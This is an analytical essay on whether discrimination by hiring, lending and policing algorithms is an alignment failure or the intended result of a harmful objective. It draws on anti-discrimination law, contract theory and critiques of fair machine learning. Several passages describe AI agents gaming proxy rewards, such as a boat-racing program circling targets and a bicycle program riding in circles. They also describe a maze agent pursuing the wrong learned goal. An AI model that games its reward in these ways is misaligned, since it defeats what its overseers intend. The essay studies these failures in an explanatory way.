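# Is Discrimination by AI Systems an Alignment Failure, or Do the Systems Do What They Were Built to Do?

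## What discrimination, specification and alignment mean

Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of groups of people by automated systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail. People who agree that a system has discriminated often disagree about whether it malfunctioned. Some say it did, because it departed from what people wanted of it. Others say the system worked as built and pursued an objective that was harmful from the start.

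An employer with high staff turnover might buy software that scores applicants by how long they will probably stay, and the software might reject more Black applicants than white ones. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes a tool of roughly this kind built by a company called Evolv. Evolv had found that one of the best predictors of quitting was how far a worker lived from work. Because American neighbourhoods are divided along racial lines, that distance can also correlate with race. Evolv knew this and dropped the variable. According to the testimony, other companies kept using it for the same purpose.

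A model that keeps distance as an input predicts turnover, which is what the employer paid for, better than it would without it. It also rejects people for living in the places where segregation left their families. Whether the model broke or worked depends on the standard used to judge it, such as the applicants' rights, the employer's aim or the instruction the programmers wrote, so inspecting the model more closely will not settle the question.

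### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination in US law, means deciding differently about someone because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An employer commits it by adding five points to every man's test score, for example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The characteristic need only be one of the factors that motivated the decision.

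Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face burdens one protected group more than others, without adequate justification. The standard example is the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither had a demonstrated connection to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as also barring practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (*Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, Teaching American History).

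A disparate-impact claim that reaches trial now has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective practice that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Whether impact without intent should count as a wrong is disputed. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch, declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal numbers will make race-based decisions to even them out, so the law should treat a disparity only as a way of detecting hidden intent. On this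 reading, an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Zheliabovskii (2026) pointed out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not amend Title VII or stop private plaintiffs from suing. The retreat went further in lending, where the federal consumer finance regulator adopted a rule in April that abandons disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

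Someone who accepts the Justice Department's view may conclude that a turnover model built without malice wrongs nobody, while someone who accepts the 1971 ruling may conclude that the model wrongs applicants if the employer cannot justify it. Measuring the model will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what applicants are owed.

### Why deleting the race column is not enough

Disparate treatment is fairly easy to spot in a trained model. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) explains that one can check whether the data include a feature for the protected class, then read the code or run experiments to see whether the model uses it. The obvious precaution is to remove the feature. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning, and rates it the easiest check to do but the hardest to defend.

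A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 500 from each of two racial groups. In group A, 100 people live far from the workplace; in group B, 350 do. In both groups, 40% of those who live far away would quit within a year, compared with 20% of those who live nearby. A model that has no data on race but rejects everyone who lives far away turns down 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Of the 450 people it rejects, 270 would have stayed the year, and 210 of them belong to group B.

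A variable that stands in for another in this way is a proxy. Distance here tracks race, but it also predicts quitting in its own right, since neighbours from the two groups quit at the same rate. Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) uses the term "proxy discrimination" more narrowly, for a neutral practice that is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group more than others. The paper's test is to add the protected trait to the model and see whether the neutral variable still predicts anything.

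They illustrate it with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. If the model included applicants' actual genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership was a proxy for genes. If the model included race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before. The higher price may still burden Black applicants more, but that would be ordinary disparate impact. The invented distance example gives the same result for race.

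Nobody at the insurer has to intend this. Historically, it was typically deliberate. Lenders who practised redlining refused to serve mostly Black districts, using the district as cover for excluding the people. A training algorithm produces the same result by looking for correlations. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a forbidden trait carries predictive information that no permitted variable captures directly, a model trained without that trait is virtually certain to pick up the information from other data. Banning the obvious substitutes, such as postcodes, pushes training towards less intuitive ones.

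So the two legal ideas conflict. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes this as a paradox, because a system must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but take it into account to avoid disparate impact.

Proxies do not require machine learning. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosopher's analysis of where bias can reside, Stinson (2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers and staffed the classes at the end of the alphabet last, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The same sorting rule did no harm at an exam Stinson once supervised. All but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian, but their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

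### How people build a scoring system

The turnover model is one of many systems that learn from labelled records. Producing a decision with such a system takes four steps, and somebody makes a choice at each one.

**The goal.** The deployer (the employer, lender, court or agency that will use the system) starts with a loose goal such as "find good employees". Barocas and Selbst stress that no amount of data will define "good". Somebody has to choose a measurable property to stand for it, such as months of service, sales per quarter or a supervisor's rating. Reasonable people will disagree about which to choose, and each can affect protected groups differently.

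The **label** is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is often a proxy too, as when an arrest stands in for a crime or a supervisor's rating for good work. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues that a measurement can only be biased relative to something else it is supposed to measure. An SAT score is an unbiased measure of skill at the SAT, but it may be biased when a college uses it to measure a student's promise. If the label is an employer's past hiring decisions, and the employer consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges, the model will learn to do the same, because training treats those decisions as correct.

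Data alone cannot show whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference between them or the way the data were produced, so an analyst has to make some assumption about this before calling the gap an error. The Gradient describes two such assumptions that computer scientists have named. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect the relevant qualities reasonably well. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, so any gap in the data comes from how the data were produced.

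**Error on past records.** The developer, which may be a separate company, now picks the inputs and a measure of error. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make its average error on the records as low as it can. It looks for the function f that minimizes the average of L(f(x), y), where x is what the employer knows about a past worker, y is the label and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The label, the penalty and any constraints make up the written objective.

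A model can have high average accuracy while misjudging a small group badly. If older workers make up 5% of the records, accuracy on them counts for about 5% of the overall score. The choice of inputs can also put a group at a disadvantage. Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's college because it costs nothing to look up but, as Barocas and Selbst observe, it may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups attend the favoured colleges less often.

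**The cut-off.** The model's output is a number, say a 37% chance of quitting within a year. Someone must decide that 35% is too high. A strict cut-off rejects many people who would have stayed, and a lax one admits many who will leave, so the choice puts a price on each kind of mistake. (The statistical measures of fairness compare such mistakes across groups.)

### What changes with a language model

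An employer can now skip most of this by giving a general-purpose language model a job description and a stack of résumés and asking for a score out of ten. The developer first trained the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then used human ratings or written principles to turn it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. Neither stage used a record of who stayed in this job, so the task has no label and nobody trained the model to minimize error on it. The employer states its goal only in the prompt.

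The meaning of "strong candidate" then comes from the model's general training. Some of what models can learn from text was visible in word embeddings, an older and much simpler technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In a study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, described in The Gradient, male names lay closer to career words and female names closer to words about home and family. A résumé screener that measured "professionalism" by closeness to career words could mark women down for their names. Current models are far more complicated, and post-training can suppress or even reverse such associations, so the embedding result identifies a possible source of bias but doesn't predict how any particular model will score a résumé.

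People still make choices, but different ones. The developer chose the training text and the principles of post-training, usually with no particular employer in mind. The employer chooses the model, the wording of the prompt and the score needed for an interview. It can't remove information about race by deleting a column, because the signals of race are scattered through names, clubs and colleges. Unless it follows up on the people it hires, it can't measure how often the scores are wrong. If it later fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own hiring records, it reintroduces a label and the problems that come with labels.

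### From what people are owed to the decision

The same five-stage chain describes both kinds of system. Each stage should preserve what matters from the one before it, but any stage can fail to do so.

| Stage | In the turnover case | How it can part from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| What affected people are owed | A fair chance at the job, whatever their race | |
| The deployer's goal | Lower turnover | The employer cares about cost and gives no weight to fairness |
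| The written objective | Predict months of service from past records | The label measures something other than what the employer wants |
| What the model learned | Long distance from work means a high risk of quitting | The model relies on a pattern that held only in the old records |
| The decision | Reject above a 35% risk | A recruiter applies the score to a different job |

For a language model the written objective comes in two parts, the developer's training objective and the deployer's prompt.

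The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the objective used in training and what the programmers intended. An employer that wants capable staff but trains a system on ratings from biased supervisors has this problem. The definition refers to programmers, but when a vendor builds the system and an employer uses it, their intentions may differ.

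Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects, because reaching something red earned the same reward in training as reaching a door.

Strictly, the paper's definition of inner alignment covers only models that are themselves optimizers, which search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside them. A turnover model just computes a number. The paper compares a model like this to a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person designed it to, but optimizes nothing itself. It also uses a wider term, "behavioral objective", for the objective that any system's behaviour appears to optimize. For scoring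 models, inner alignment therefore has to mean, more loosely, a match between the written objective and the behavioral objective.

In a hiring version of the red doors, a company spends one year paying a retention bonus to everyone it recruits through a job site that mostly young people use. That year's records show that recruits from the site were more likely to stay. After the bonus ends, the model trained on those records still favours the site, and older applicants lose out for a reason no longer related to turnover. One could also blame the written objective, which measured only accuracy on past records. The distinction between inner and outer alignment is often blurred like this in systems that learn from labels.

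An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from a specified target further up the chain. The target must be named because it may be the deployer's goal or society's norms about what people are owed. A specification success is a system that pursues the objective its makers wrote and meant, where the harm comes from that objective. Each step in the chain, from the makers' goal down to the decision, is consistent with the one before it.

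In 2015, Barocas and Selbst made a similar distinction for lawyers, between models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" and models that discriminate because they are "too good". They thought disparate-impact law could in theory deal more easily with the first kind, which are faulty or inaccurate. The second kind are accurate models that work through proxies. These reflect a real and uneven distribution of something the employer legitimately wants, and Barocas and Selbst judged that the law does not handle them well.

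The distance model is of the "too good" kind. It is a specification success when judged by the employer's wish for lower turnover, but the same decisions are an alignment failure when judged by a norm that nobody should lose a job because of residential segregation. In the terms some researchers use, the first comparison tests direct alignment, which is alignment with the operator's goals, and the second tests social alignment, which is alignment with the goals of everyone affected.

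## The view that discrimination is an alignment failure

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) wrote in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning are "fundamentally alignment problems". They see the same problem in unfair hiring software and in a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the program with points, and it learned to circle a group of targets that earned them, without ever finishing the race. An employer who wants to choose applicants by ability, and not by race or gender, also has to express a complicated goal in a form that an algorithm can optimize.

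In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) took a similar view of racially biased parole recommendations and of facial analysis that works badly for women and non-white people. They called such cases "social value misalignment" because the systems depart from fairness and from "what we as a society want them to do".

### Why nobody writes down everything they want

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. In theory, the principal could write a complete contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Under that contract, an agent who followed only her own interest would do exactly what the principal wanted.

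A reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour, has the same form. Let R(s, a) be the written reward for taking action a in situation s, and let V(s, a) be how much people actually value that action. The designer can make R and V agree in the situations they think of. In other situations R and V may differ, and the machine still acts to get a high R.

Real contracts are never complete. People can't foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some things matter, but nobody can describe them or prove them to a court. Parties sometimes leave a question open on purpose, expecting to settle it when they know more. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, since neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell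 and Hadfield argue that designers of rewards run into most of the same limits, and that misspecified rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts still work because people interpret them in light of law and social norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from AI safety research, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it knocks the vase over. A woman paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other people would criticize her, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call her unstated duty to avoid the vase an implied term. Courts and custom supply such terms, and both sides can sign a contract with gaps because they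 know this beforehand.

Suppose an employer pays a recruiter a bonus for every hire who stays a year, under an agreement that doesn't mention race. If she notices that white hires stay longer and starts rejecting Black applicants, she can't defend herself by pointing to the agreement, because Title VII forbids what she did and the employer's instructions always included that limit. A turnover model is similarly rewarded for low error on past records, but it is trained without that implied limit. If it infers race from postcodes and colleges and lowers applicants' scores for it, that is a failure of outer alignment, because the model may meet its written objective perfectly and still miss the employer's goal, which included the ban.

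The scope of the implied term is less clear. It plainly covers disparate treatment, but whether it covers a neutral rule, such as one based on distance from work, depends on the unsettled law of disparate impact. The same uncertainty would apply to a human recruiter who rejected people for living far away.

The contracting argument also takes its norms from the surrounding community, so on its own it makes discrimination a misalignment only where people already condemn it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can read a community's norms "whatever its content". A machine that did this well in an American mortgage office of the 1930s would have learned to refuse loans in Black districts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for any attempt to align AI with law, since the law may require racial discrimination. It mentions international human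 rights as a possible standard in such cases.

### Can machines learn the missing terms?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can work out which actions a community would punish and treat those actions as less desirable. They think writing all the norms into the reward is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, added that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough, because norms change.

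Two papers with Hadfield as a co-author have since tested language models on this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put a model into a simulated café or shop where everyone else was subject to a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. The models learned mainly from their own punished moves and very little from what others did. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong guess about the rule while 173 moves by other agents contradicted it.

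In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had models join group debates as newcomers. The other members withheld their reasoning from anyone who broke a hidden style rule. When the group also had habits that nobody enforced, the models adopted both the rule and the habits, even when they were penalized for copying the habits.

Both teams used arbitrary rules so that no model could have learned them in training. But the ban on racial discrimination appears often in any large body of English text, so a current language model that marks down Black applicants has probably learned the norm. The original argument fits older scoring models better, because a model that predicts turnover has no information about law or custom. The result on copied habits may still matter for hiring, since an agent that learns a workplace's habits by watching could also learn who tends to be passed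 over there and treat that as another rule.

### Biased classifiers and misbehaving agents

The science writer Brian Christian brought this view to a wide readership with *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which discusses biased classifiers and misbehaving agents together. He told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that while researching the book he had a hunch that people working on AI safety and people working on fairness were "part of the same project", because both wanted machine learning systems to do what we want. He thought this was true whether the system was a parole classifier with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he suggested this to disagreed.

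One of Christian's examples of a misbehaving agent comes from Danish researchers in the 1990s, who trained a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. The program would never have got there by chance, so they gave it points for progress on the way, but they forgot to take points away for moving away from the destination. The program rode in circles as fast as it could, earning points on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

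A parole classifier can go wrong in much the same way, because somebody chose a measurable stand-in for the real goal and training found whatever satisfied it. Christian told CITRIS in *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems* that computer science courses have tended to treat the data and the objective as given, leaving only the model to find. He compared two scores that a court might use before a trial, which look equally scientific. One predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing, which the court always finds out. The other predicts whether the defendant will commit a nonviolent offence, and the police never hear about most of those.

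The two failures have similar causes but differ in who notices them. When the Danish researchers came back after a long weekend, they saw at once that the program was useless to them. A parole score that is harsher on Black defendants may still predict rearrest well enough to satisfy the court that uses it.

### Wrong objectives and unequal information

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the same economics but gives more general conditions for misalignment. It can arise whenever a system's objective differs from the true objective of the people who delegated the task, or whenever those people and the system have unequal information.

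LaCroix illustrates the first condition with predictive policing. The police want less crime, so they buy a model that predicts where crime will happen. Because nobody can observe future crime, the model learns from past arrests, which are a better record of where officers went than of where people broke the law. The police use the predictions to send more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. They make more arrests there, and the next model learns from those arrests.

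The second condition can cause trouble even if the objective is perfect. A department that can't see how the model reaches its forecasts, and can check them only against more arrests, can't tell good forecasts from bad ones. The contracting argument is mainly about what designers fail to write down, but even a designer who has written everything correctly may be unable to find out whether the machine is doing it.

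### What the view predicts

If discrimination is a gap between what an AI system's makers wanted and what they specified, we would expect the makers to be surprised by it in most cases and to fix it once someone tells them. We would also expect specifying more of what they want to help.

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, a well-known incident that supports the first prediction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the label probably hurt Google on everything it cared about, including users, advertisers and recruitment, none of which was in the tagging system's reward. A commenter on *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* pointed out that better photographs might not have been enough, because the label repeated an old racist slur and no collection of labelled pictures could have taught the system that history. Google's engineers knew about the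 slur, as the woman carrying boxes knew about vases, but the model lacked that information.

The evidence on repair is more mixed. According to the same review, *Wired* reported in 2018 that Google still had the "gorilla" label switched off. That stops the insult but doesn't teach the model to tell people from apes. Christian suggested to CITRIS that a model able to estimate its own uncertainty might have withheld the caption. A better example of repair is a health-care algorithm whose developer changed what it predicted, working with the researchers who had found its bias.

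GPT-5.6 Sol's score jumped once researchers told it the rule, which is direct evidence that stating a norm can help, at least when the norm is simple and the model can read instructions. Contract economics gives a reason for caution. Teachers paid by test scores spend less time on everything the tests don't measure, so a school may do better to pay them a fixed salary. Likewise, an employer that adds one measurable fairness target to a hiring model may meet that target but do worse on something harder to measure.

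The model is also only one part of a decision. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) conclude that even perfectly fair components don't guarantee a fair system. They describe a child-welfare agency that introduced a more accurate tool for flagging high-risk cases, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified.

### Does the word still explain anything?

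In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that "misalignment" may become a "catch-all explanation for failure". If any bad result proves misalignment, calling a system misaligned adds no information beyond the fact that something bad happened. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, so Großmann wants people to define the target before they look at the results.

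Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield invite this objection with their general definition, which calls a system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans". Those humans include everyone the system affects. An applicant who loses a job to a stronger candidate is affected and worse off, so by this definition every hiring system is misaligned, even a perfectly fair one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that some misalignment with somebody's values is inevitable, because no way of combining people's values suits everyone.

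The argument from implied terms is narrower and withstands objections better. A court doesn't treat every disappointment as a breach of contract. The woman carrying boxes has an implied duty to avoid the vase, but no duty to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Similarly, a hospital that rejects a nurse because she has no licence harms her without breaking a norm, whereas rejecting a nurse because she is Black breaks a rule that applied before the hospital bought any software.

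Anyone who calls discrimination an alignment failure has to say which rule the system should have followed. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) criticizes researchers who invoke "fairness" without specifying which behaviour they want to align, whose norms they mean or how they would measure success. For a hiring model, a usable claim might be that US employment law, as it stood when the employer bought the model, forbids it to score two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race. An auditor could then test whether the model does this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race.

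Even a narrow rule can leave hard choices. Großmann cites a 2016 project to remove gender bias from word embeddings, in which researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

### Deployers who change nothing

Evolv dropped distance from its turnover model, as this view would predict, but other companies kept the variable. If those companies also knew about its link with race, it is hard to say that their models departed from what they wanted.

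One reply is that the ban on racial discrimination is an implied term that the employer can't waive. Some implied terms only fill gaps, and the parties can agree on something else, but this one protects the applicant, who has no part in the deal between the employer and the software company. This is legally correct, but it shifts the accusation from the system to the employer. An employer who knowingly keeps an unlawful variable has broken society's rules using a system that worked as the employer intended.

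LaCroix replies that the applicants' interests matter to alignment too. LaCroix calls the people who build, sell and use a system its shareholders, and the people it affects its stakeholders. A model can serve its shareholders well and still be badly misaligned with its stakeholders. Discrimination is then still misalignment, but two of the predictions no longer follow, because a company whose goals the model already serves has no reason to be surprised by the discrimination or to fix it.

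Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could answer that companies do care about such norms, if only because they lose customers, staff and reputation when they break them. But they lose these only if somebody finds out. Google's users could see the label on their own photographs and complain in public, whereas a person whom a turnover model rejects for living too far away usually gets a rejection without an explanation.

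## The view that the system does what it was built to do

A company that loses nothing when its software harms people has little reason to change the software. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) started from this point in their critique of fair machine learning, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. They argued that researchers in the field had adopted AI safety's view that harm happens because a designer picks the wrong objective or lacks good data, and so the researchers supply better methods. But a method only helps if the company running the system is willing and able to use it.

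Sometimes a company wants to correct its system but can't. Niantic's phone game Pokémon Go placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because of an imbalance in the data behind its maps, and the company struggled to fix this. Other companies may not want to correct their systems. Overdorf and colleagues mention a lawsuit that accused Facebook of inflating the time people spent watching videos by as much as 900% to earn more from advertising. A company facing such an accusation can call the error a machine-learning accident, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise.

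Even a company that is willing and able to treat groups equally may be pursuing a goal that conflicts with fairness. Uber could adjust the algorithm that matches drivers with riders so that drivers of every race find work equally often and earn the same. But if it also tunes the matching to keep pay low, drivers of every race will be equally underpaid. Similarly, a lender could spread expensive subprime loans evenly across groups. Both systems would pass a test that compares groups, because such a test doesn't evaluate the system's purpose.

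In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025), an economist at Oxford, extends this argument to AI in general. He thinks computer scientists tend to treat any bad outcome as an optimization error, meaning that the algorithm failed to maximize its objective. He thinks the algorithm usually maximizes its objective well enough, but that the objective suits the people who control the data, computers, expertise and energy, and harms others. For example, a program that never offers interviews to people who probably look after children or elderly relatives may be very good for an employer's profits.

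Kasy also objects to a common definition of bias. When a hiring program picks a man over a woman, economists and computer scientists often call the choice biased only if hiring the woman would have been more profitable. By that definition, excluding someone is never biased if it is profitable, and removing all bias from a program means making it as profitable as possible.

Autor (2026), an MIT economist who reviewed the book, found its central claim "almost self-evidently correct", but added that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the claim is about AI in particular or corporate power in general. The interview program is also hypothetical. It shows that profit and fairness can conflict, but not how often that conflict causes discrimination in real systems.

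### A fair specification in an unfair world

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by much the same team, explains how a machine can pass its fairness tests and still have unfair results. It uses the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between a requirement, which describes how the world should be once the machine is running, and a specification, which describes what the machine should do with its inputs and outputs. Engineers rely on assumptions about the world to connect the two. If an assumption is false, the machine can meet the specification without meeting the requirement.

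Software could divide police patrols fairly between neighbourhoods and still do more harm to minority residents, if encounters with the police are more dangerous for them. In a real case, Uber applies the same rule to all drivers, blocking those with poor customer ratings, but customers' ratings are biased against minority drivers.

The paper also puts the problem in mathematical terms. Let θ stand for the settings of a system, U(θ) for the provider's gain, B(θ) for the real benefit to people and their surroundings, and B̂(θ) for the provider's estimate of that benefit. Kulynych and colleagues imagine an ideal provider. It considers only settings at which it can't raise U without lowering B̂, or the reverse, and from these it picks the one with the highest B̂. Call that θ\*. If it had known the true B, it would have picked θ° instead. The harm is

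ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°),

which is negative when the wrong estimate leaves people worse off. For one well-behaved class of functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate, so doubling a small error makes the harm about four times as large.

This part of the argument supports the contracting view. The ideal provider wants to benefit people but fails because its specification leaves something out, just as the robot's reward left out the vase. That is an outer alignment failure by the definitions used here. Kulynych and colleagues come closer to Kasy's view when they stop assuming an ideal provider. They note that some providers have no reason to care about B at all, and they expect more harm in those cases. Some systems also have harmful purposes, which better information won't fix. For example, surveillance cameras that recognize every skin colour equally well still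 take away everyone's privacy.

### A bandage for a bandage

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) distinguishes two questions people may have in mind when they ask whether an algorithm can be fair. The first is about its statistical properties, such as whether it makes mistakes equally often in two groups. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fair machine learning, thinks these properties have only a tenuous connection with what happens to people, and that treating them as an answer about justice is the category error of his title. The second question is about the whole decision-making system, including the organization, the staff who act on the scores and the people they decide about, and nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm alone.

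He judges that a decade of research and campaigning on algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. One reason is that a disparity is often a symptom of a broken institution. Many employers don't know how to pick good staff, so they buy screening software that lets them avoid the problem. Auditing that software for bias is "a bandage for a bandage". He admits it is hard to test whether such audits delay deeper reforms or are merely ineffective.

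In other cases, the harm stems mainly from people's inability to appeal, as when the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of welfare fraud. The remaining cases stem from political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said that it considered only cost and efficiency. According to an investigation, a Black resident's chance of living in one of the chosen areas was less than half a white resident's. Narayanan calls a pure cost-cutting rule unjust here because it perpetuates old inequalities. But he doesn't think scholars can settle how large a disparity is acceptable, or how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should have to repair. He leaves those questions to democratic politics, and warns that most Americans dislike redistribution.

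Amazon's system apparently did what Amazon wanted, so it fits the view that these systems work as built. Other parts of Narayanan's essay fit that view less well. He says companies and governments have generally been willing to fix the problem in the few cases where it really was just a discriminatory algorithm. His examples include Amazon scrapping a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police changing a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect the willingness to fix these systems, and Kasy would expect the need for pressure.

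The essay also casts doubt on whether anybody chose the objective. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that officials seldom agree on their values before looking for a policy to serve them. Instead, they compare policies and learn what they value by choosing one. A machine-learning system needs its goal in advance, so the choice may fall to programmers, who may pick whatever is technically convenient. The system would then pursue an objective that the agency using it never really intended.

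### What "intended" can mean

People who say a discriminatory result was intended may mean that somebody sought it, or that somebody foresaw it and went ahead. They may also mean only that somebody built the system on purpose, which is true of every system.

Kasy gives the example of a health insurer whose algorithm screens out people who will probably develop chronic illnesses or disabilities. If the insurer trained the algorithm to find and avoid these people, the exclusion is intentional, because an algorithm that let them through would be useless to the insurer.

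The interview program that drops carers could be different. Suppose the employer only wants staff who never cancel a shift. It knows from its own figures that most of the people the program drops for this reason are women, but it keeps the program because the alternatives cost more. It isn't trying to exclude women, and would gladly take equally reliable staff without the gap, but it has foreseen the discrimination and accepted it.

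Nobody seems to have looked for the gap in Pokémon Go before players and reporters noticed it. Niantic gained nothing from empty neighbourhoods, and would presumably have drawn its maps differently if it had known about the gap and had better data.

Discrimination is a specification success when somebody sought it, or foresaw and accepted it. Even if the employer meant only to fill its shifts, it knew what the objective would do to women, could have changed it, and decided that reliability justified the harm. A gap that nobody looked for isn't a specification success, even if the model did exactly what its code required, because nobody had weighed the harm against the objective and chosen to proceed.

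A disparity that a company didn't know about can become one it accepts without any change to the system's code. Amazon may not have checked the racial makeup of the neighbourhoods before the 2016 investigation, but if it had left its delivery map unchanged afterwards, it would have been accepting the disparity. Companies can also avoid checking so that they never have to decide whether to accept a disparity. If a check is easy and the risk is well known, as racial and gender gaps in hiring software now are, a company that chooses not to check has in effect accepted whatever it would have found.

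Outsiders rarely know what a company knew about a gap, and the company has an incentive to deny knowing. Its response when someone reports the gap is better evidence. Niantic, for example, tried to fix its maps. The companies that kept distance from work in their turnover models accepted the result if they knew that distance was linked with race.

### Would a better model close the gap?

If discrimination comes from the objective, better optimization should leave it in place or make it worse. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the employer who wants reliable shift workers, and 150 of the women and 50 of the men have care duties. A crude model detects 60% of the carers, mistakes 10% of the other applicants for carers, and rejects everyone in both groups. It turns down 125 women (25%) and 75 men (15%).

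The employer then buys a better model, which detects 90% of the carers and mistakes only 2% of everyone else for carers. It rejects 142 women and 54 men. The total number of rejections has hardly changed, but the gap between women's and men's rejection rates has grown from 10 percentage points to almost 18. The crude model's mistakes had hidden part of the gap that results from rejecting carers, as the employer asked.

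Other gaps shrink as models improve. If a model misjudges women because it has seen too few of them, more data may help both the women and the employer. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats the decision-maker's goal and fairness between groups as separate objectives and looks for the best available combinations of the two, called the Pareto frontier. On the frontier, a deployer can't narrow the gap without doing worse on its goal. A deployer with a poor system isn't on the frontier and may be able to narrow the gap and do better on its goal at the same time.

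Narayanan cites evidence of this kind of double gain in a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others, which compared judges' decisions about jailing people before trial with an algorithm's predictions. In one simulation, using the predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, and the study found that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. So the claim that optimization preserves or widens a gap holds only for discriminatory systems whose objective itself produces the gap. One way to identify them is to improve the model's accuracy and see whether the gap shrinks.

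### Law, bargaining power and refusal

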